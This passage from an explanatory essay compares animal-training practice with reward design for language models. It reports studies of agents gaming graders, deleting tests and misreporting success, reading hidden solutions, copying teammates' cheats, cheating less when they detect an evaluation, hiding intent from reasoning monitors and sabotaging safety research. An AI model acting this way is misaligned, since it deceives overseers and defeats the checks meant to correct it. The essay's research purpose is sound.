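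With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviors the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. They taught it one of these, driving to a cylinder, by luring, a method from animal training. They trained the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave it a large reward. Afterward the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviors but failed to learn this one or to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

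The lure worked partly because the large reward strengthened almost everything the robot had done since training began, which no animal trainer can make a reward do. The credit an action received from an ordinary reward halved for about every half second between the action and the reward, while credit from the large reward took nearly four minutes to halve. A fish mostly strengthens what a dolphin did just before getting it. The robot tests are also only a demonstration, because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both programs worked.

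### Which learners people teach best

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested which kinds of learning programs people could teach successfully. They recruited 791 people online to teach virtual dogs, which learned in different ways, to go home from any of four tiles in a row. The dog started on the tile next to the door, so it could get home at once without learning anything about the other three. A good teacher therefore had to teach it to move away from the door first, and then teach it to go back.

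The researchers proved that an ideal teacher who knows how the programs work can teach all of them equally fast, in about 11 steps on average. People were given up to 40 steps and succeeded with about half the dogs whose discount factor was 0, but with less than a quarter of those whose discount factor was 0.9. Even successful lessons usually took more than 20 steps. Seeing in advance how each reward would change the dog's preferences made successful lessons slightly shorter but didn't make success more likely.

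This supports TAMER's design, which ignores later rewards. But dogs that treated rewards as signals of correctness, as people expect according to Ho's theory, learned only 26 to 33 percent of the time. This may be because the task required teachers to undo what they had taught. Suppose a dog has received three punishments of −1 for going right. If it averages its feedback, it needs four rewards of +1 before it rates going right above zero. The dogs people taught best gave the latest reward a weight of 0.9, so a single +1 would raise their rating to about 0.8. Teachers may have done well with these dogs mainly because they could correct their mistakes quickly.

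### Which trainers' practices the experiments test

Raising the standard as the learner improves is the best-supported technique. People training the virtual dogs did this without being told to, and COACH shows that a program can learn from such feedback. Rewarding promptly also has some support, since people taught programs better when only the immediate reward mattered. The evidence for luring comes from only one robot and one expert.

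Marine mammal trainers' practice of using only rewards does not transfer so easily to learning programs. The far-sighted programs that did well in Knox and Stone's grid had received the most negative feedback, and potential-based shaping has to subtract reward for backward steps. Trainers avoid punishment partly because it may make an animal withdraw or attack them, but neither danger applies to a program in a grid.

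None of these experiments tested variable schedules, the neutral pause after an error, or ways of keeping the trainer from giving away the answer. Extinction hardly arises, because TAMER and COACH both ignore silence. Feedback on single actions has also become less common. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reports that "learning from human feedback" now often means learning from comparisons between pairs of outputs. A person who compared two complete walks would presumably prefer the one that ended in the house, which would remove Fido's reason to pace. But simply choosing between two walks doesn't show how much better one is, so it leaves no room for differential feedback. Metz and colleagues consider such comparisons very limited and argue for a wider range of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar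 and Chetouani, 2020) describes one alternative, corrective feedback, in which the person tells the program what it should have done.

The people in these studies were mostly online volunteers, museum visitors and researchers, so the results are weak evidence of how skilled trainers would teach a program. Repeating Ho's garden experiment with professional trainers would be an easy way to find out. A dolphin trainer might give a reward only at the door of the house, or might create the same reward loops as the other participants.

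## Trainers' practices compared with feedback design for language models

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system, to work through a task in many steps. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of these figures with others from the same test, taken from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

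| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied here, but in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent.

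The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

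Serious cases are less common in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked.

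Most of this would count as exploitation in an animal. The table pairs trainers' practices with their nearest counterparts for language models.

| Trainers' practice | Counterpart for a language model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the contingency | Tests that the model can't edit or see | Transfers |
| Stopping exploitation early | Removing hacks before the model or other agents repeat them | Transfers |
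| Rewarding an alternative | Rewarding a rule against cheating | Failed when the reward came in a different setting |
| Rewarding a correct "nothing here" | Credit for reporting that a task is impossible | Untested |
| Blinding | Hidden tests, and raters who don't see the model's own account | Transfers in part |
| Avoiding punishment | Leaving the model's visible reasoning out of the reward | Transfers |
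| None | Telling the model that a hack is allowed during training | No clear animal parallel |
| Choosing an act that suits the species | Training on tasks the model can already partly do | Transfers in part, against the opposite kind of drift |

### Repairing the grader

A grader that checks only whether a program's tests pass will also reward a model that edits the tests or writes the expected answers into its code. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that they could exploit in similar ways, by skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with the evaluation functions. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from an institute that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Thaman's finding that the model wrote an explicit rationale in 72 percent of hacking episodes. Thaman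 takes this as a sign that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

The repair is usually easy to describe. The developer restores the original tests before grading, so that the model gains nothing by editing them, and adds tests the model has never seen, so that memorized answers fail. The developer is better off than the dolphin trainer, who could not reward the dolphin for litter without also rewarding either tearing or hiding.

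Once cheats score zero, how fast the cheating declines depends on how often the model still does honest work. Suppose a model cheats in 90 percent of its attempts, and its honest code passes half the time. Under the simplest training rule, attempts that score zero don't change the model, so it learns only from the one attempt in 20 that is honest and passes. If it cheats in 99.9 percent of attempts, it learns from only one in 2,000. The developer may then do better to return to a version of the model saved before the cheating became common.

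Developers who close one loophole also learn little about the next. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. In some games they hid a file containing the solution, and in others they left a bug in the game's visible source code. Software recorded whether the model used the file or bug, so nobody had to judge its intentions.

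| Model | Read the hidden solution | Exploited the bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% |

Each percentage is the share of three-game sequences in which the model used the opening at least once. Reading a hidden file counts as a hack whatever the model does afterward. GPT-5.4 read none of them, so a developer who tested it only with hidden files would have concluded that it didn't cheat.

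Trainers' practice of repairing the contingency, the rule that links behavior to reward, transfers to models because it doesn't depend on the kind of learner. But the evidence that learners exploit gaps in the rule is stronger than the evidence that repairs work. The most useful new experiment would be to close a gap at different points in training and measure how long the cheating lasts afterward.

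### Stopping a hack before it spreads

When an animal exploits a reward scheme, trainers try to stop it early because every reward strengthens the behavior. In language models, one hack can lead to others in at least three ways: through the model's memory of a session, through what other agents have done, and through training.

Roth and colleagues had three models each play 20 sequences of ten Wordle games, with the earlier games in a sequence kept in memory. The models often needed several games to find the file containing the hidden solution, but after the first hack they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", which is too strong. A model that has hacked once has shown that it will hack when it finds the solution, and it now has the file's location in memory. Both would make a second hack more likely even if the first didn't change how inclined the model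 was to hack. The model's parameters also didn't change, so starting a new session should erase the habit.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling what agents saw. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents built on six leading models worked on problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

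Labeling the cheat as rejected did little to stop agents from copying it. When Vaid changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat labeled rejected, and nearly all copied one labeled accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated, far below 94 percent. A review may therefore help, but the two figures may come from different setups.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The captive killer whales that baited gulls had also all watched another whale do it first. Unlike a trainer, who can't make a whale forget what it saw, a developer can delete a cheat from the shared record. Vaid's results suggest that deleting it is safer than leaving it there with a label.

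Training a model on minor reward hacks can lead it to more serious ones. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on examples of hacks that did minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. On tasks where hacking required evading oversight, the rate rose from 23 to 50 percent after training only on tasks without oversight. This resembles shaping, except that nobody wanted the more extreme behavior. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the hacking may generalize less across the more varied tasks of real work.

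Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used actual rewards to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks whose graders it could cheat. Its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent in tests on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating.

It is harder to tell whether learning to cheat makes a model dishonest in general. One version of the model lied more on a separate honesty test after the hackable training, but training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which nobody had deliberately made hackable, also increased lying. Cheating therefore can't explain the whole increase, and experiments without a comparison group trained on ordinary tasks may overstate its effect.

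### Rewarding the rule in the wrong place

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a rule against cheating beforehand. They wrote five-rule constitutions, documents that set out how the model should behave, and included a rule never to game an evaluation. They trained copies of the model on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with rewards from another model that judged whether each answer followed the constitution.

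After this training, the copies gamed the score less than the original model did on conversational tasks, such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". But when they then went through the hackable coding training, they still learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

The researchers next tried rewarding both at once. About a quarter of each training step consisted of questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure, and the rest consisted of hackable coding tasks. This is close to differential reinforcement, but it didn't reduce cheating on the coding tests. On the conversational tasks, however, the copies with a constitution cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training.

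An animal trainer would probably have expected this. Skinner's pigeon pecked at a different rhythm for each color of its key. Here, the type of task was the cue, since the model was rewarded for following the rule in conversations and for cheating in coding tasks. Training also kept rewarding the cheating, whereas a trainer who wants a dog to sit instead of jumping stops rewarding the jump.

The result counts against rewarding honesty in one setting and cheating in another, but not against rewarding an alternative to cheating in general. A fairer test would reward honest work within the coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues point out that they studied one small model and that all their coding tasks were hackable, which is unlikely in real training. They also varied the reasons given for the rules. Some copies of the model learned the rules without reasons, some learned that the rules were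 binding because the constitution assigned them, and others learned to derive them from a broader value. After the hackable training, the two kinds they tested cheated about equally often.

### Credit for saying that a task is impossible

Some programming benchmarks work like a dog handler's blank searches. Khursheed and colleagues used ordinary programming problems with tests changed to contradict the instructions. A model can't satisfy both, so a pass means that it cheated or wrote special code to fit the tests. The honest response is to report the contradiction.

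Models seem to cheat more when tasks are very hard or impossible. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and a disk-moving puzzle harder by adding disks. Most models hacked more as the difficulty rose. According to METR, the agents that first looked for a way to cheat in the July 2026 incident had usually received impossible tasks by mistake.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, so this practice is untested here. A calculation shows what it would need. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 and a correct report of impossibility earns *k*. The model puts the chance that the task is impossible at *u*, and the grader catches a cheat with probability *d*. Cheating then earns 1 − *d* on average and reporting earns *ku*, so reporting pays better when

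*k* > (1 − *d*) / *u*.

The table gives the smallest sufficient credit when the model is 90 percent sure that the task is impossible.

| Cheats the grader catches | Credit needed for a correct report |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.06 |

A trainer who knows a room is empty won't reward a dog for a false alert there, but a model that cheats on an impossible task gets full marks unless the grader catches it. If the grader catches no cheating, the developer would have to reward an honest report that the task is impossible more highly than a solution. Rewarding honest reports therefore works best alongside a repaired grader, because a small reward is then enough.

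The credit could also teach a model to give up too soon, as a dog might signal "nothing here" without sniffing. Suppose half of a set of hard tasks are impossible and the model can honestly solve half of the others. With *k* at 0.56, reporting impossibility at once earns 0.28 on average per task. Working first, and reporting only after failing, earns 0.25 for the solutions plus the same 0.28 for the reports, or 0.53. Giving up early therefore earns less unless the developer also deducts more than 0.25 for the length of the model's work.

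The developer also has to know which tasks are impossible. That is easy when someone has made them impossible on purpose, but in the July incident nobody had realized that some of the tasks were broken, so an honest report that a task couldn't be done would probably have looked like a failure.

### What to hide, and from whom

Trainers of detection dogs hide the answer from the handler. Developers of language models can also find it useful to hide the tests from the model, to hide the model's own account of its work from the person judging it, and to keep the model from knowing that it is being evaluated.

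Hidden tests are the simplest of these. A model can't write the expected answers into its code if it has no access to them. Gray Swan similarly keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in later models' training data.

The person judging the work is a weaker point. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Those people rewarded signs of a good answer, such as a confident, well-organized argument, so the model learned to produce those signs.

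After skimming some of Fable 5.2's runs that the grader had marked as cheating, including the model's own account of its work, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Asking the model directly may not help much either, since most of the models that the British institute caught cheating didn't admit it afterward.

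The remedy resembles scoring a dog from video without knowing what its handler thinks. One person runs and inspects the code without reading the model's summary, and another compares the summary with what the code does. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know the user's stated opinion is less likely to be swayed when the model flatters the user or agrees with that opinion. Withholding this information works for code and for questions with checkable answers, but less well for advice or essays, where the persuasive writing is part of what the rater has to judge.

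The evaluation itself is the hardest thing to hide. Peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line at the start saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model evidently responded to the line, and the older one hardly did. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covers one task, and the line is a much more obvious signal than most models would encounter. Even so, a model that cheats less when it recognizes a test will look more honest in testing than it is in actual use. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a control task that wasn't designed to invite cheating but had exploitable flaws.

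Blinding therefore only partly carries over to language models. Clever Hans failed as soon as his questioners didn't know the answer, so that one change was enough to expose him. If a model can recognize tests, its developer also has to make them look like ordinary work, and keep them convincing for later models, which may be better at telling the difference.

### Penalties that hide the evidence

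Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have a second model read it for signs of cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read the reasoning caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks than one that was given only the actions.

They then penalized agents during training when the monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. A small amount of this training helped. With more, agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intentions in their reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues followed this work's recommendation and left the reasoning out of their own rewards.

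An invented example shows why the penalty can backfire. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, honest code passes 30 percent of the time, and the developer subtracts 2 whenever the monitor flags an attempt. The monitor flags 90 percent of cheats that the model describes in its reasoning, 10 percent of those it doesn't, and 2 percent of honest attempts.

| What the model does | Average reward before penalties | Average penalty | Total |
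|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Cheats and describes it | 1.00 | 1.80 | −0.80 |
| Cheats without describing it | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The penalty makes silent cheating the best choice and open cheating the worst. Honest work would be the best choice only if the penalty exceeded 8.75. A penalty that large would reduce the average reward for an honest attempt by 0.175 through false accusations alone, so honest work on a task that the model solves less than 17.5 percent of the time would earn a negative reward on average.

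The dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is at home is a close parallel. In both cases the penalty depends on someone noticing, and the learner can avoid being noticed without giving up the behavior. The developer is worse off than the owner in one respect, because training the signs of cheating out of the model's reasoning removes the best means of finding it, while the owner can still tell from a warm sofa that the dog has been on it.

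Khursheed and colleagues' other experiment shows that penalizing harmful answers to one form of a request can fail to prevent them when the request is disguised. They rewarded a model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain words. Within 60 training steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 percent of rewritten requests it had not seen in training, up from 8 percent, but still refused nearly all the plain ones. The model had refused plain requests from the start, so the penalty only had to preserve that behavior.

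Training can make a model's cheating harder to detect even when nobody penalizes its reasoning. After the hackable coding training, monitors caught a smaller share of cheats by the models with a constitution than by the original model on one of the two coding tests. The trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. In the experiment with harmful requests, 92 percent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that argued the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One argument was that a homemade knife is "just a small weapon".

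Developers thus have reason to share trainers' reluctance to punish, because punishing a model risks leaving them unable to see what it is doing. Trainers in the water are reluctant because they fear the animal will attack them. Monitoring can still help developers find and repair a faulty grader.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Anthropic found a remedy that depends on the learner understanding language. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. They call this technique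 inoculation prompting.

A likely explanation is that when a model cheats against its instructions, it is rewarded for ignoring what people want, and training may strengthen that tendency generally. If the instructions permit the same act, the model can earn the reward while still following them.

The closest equivalent to inoculation in animal training is a discriminative stimulus. An owner can teach a dog to jump up only when she pats her chest, and the dog will then jump less at other times. But this only controls when the dog jumps. The main benefit of inoculation is to stop one rewarded misbehavior from leading to others, and there is no reason to think that a dog rewarded for jumping without permission would also start stealing food.

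Permission to hack may have to be part of the task to prevent wider misbehavior. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny in which models first trained on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Those documents didn't prevent the wider misbehavior once the models learned to hack. Inoculation also doesn't stop the hacking, so it is a way to limit the damage from gaps in the reward scheme that a developer hasn't found or can't close.

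Forbidding a hack when the model is in use helps somewhat. Roth and colleagues gave five models either the rules of a game alone, an instruction to follow the rules strictly, or an explicit ban on hacking. Each stricter instruction reduced hacking in all five models, but even the ban didn't end it. Raising the stakes, such as by threatening to replace a model if it lost, had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under that threat. The researchers couldn't explain why.

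### Keeping the reasoning readable

The Brelands dealt with drift by choosing acts close to what their animals already did, such as a dance built on a chicken's scratching. Language models drift in the opposite direction, away from the human language they started with. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example from Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge.

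Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which models performed considerably worse when the unreadable passages were removed from their reasoning. Penalizing odd language may therefore remove something the model uses. This fits the finding that penalizing DeepSeek-R1-Zero for mixing languages made it less successful.

Some drift may be unavoidable on the hardest problems. If people usually reason their way to a wrong answer, a model that gets the right one must either reason differently from people or write what people would write and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. In the second case, the words look normal but no longer mean what they usually do, which would mislead a monitor more than obvious gibberish would.

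The Brelands' remedy has a counterpart in language model training, even though the drift is in the opposite direction. Rewards cause the extra drift on tasks that are new to the model, so a developer can keep the reasoning more readable by choosing tasks close to what the model can already do, or by first teaching a new skill from written examples. But choosing familiar tasks has the same limit as the Brelands' remedy, because developers use rewards largely to get abilities that a model doesn't yet have.

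Drift also makes monitoring by a similar model less reliable. Models develop different habits of language in different training runs, so a monitor may fail to interpret another model's reasoning even if both were trained the same way. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer could test how many known cheats it detects in reasoning from earlier runs, and repeat the test as training continues.
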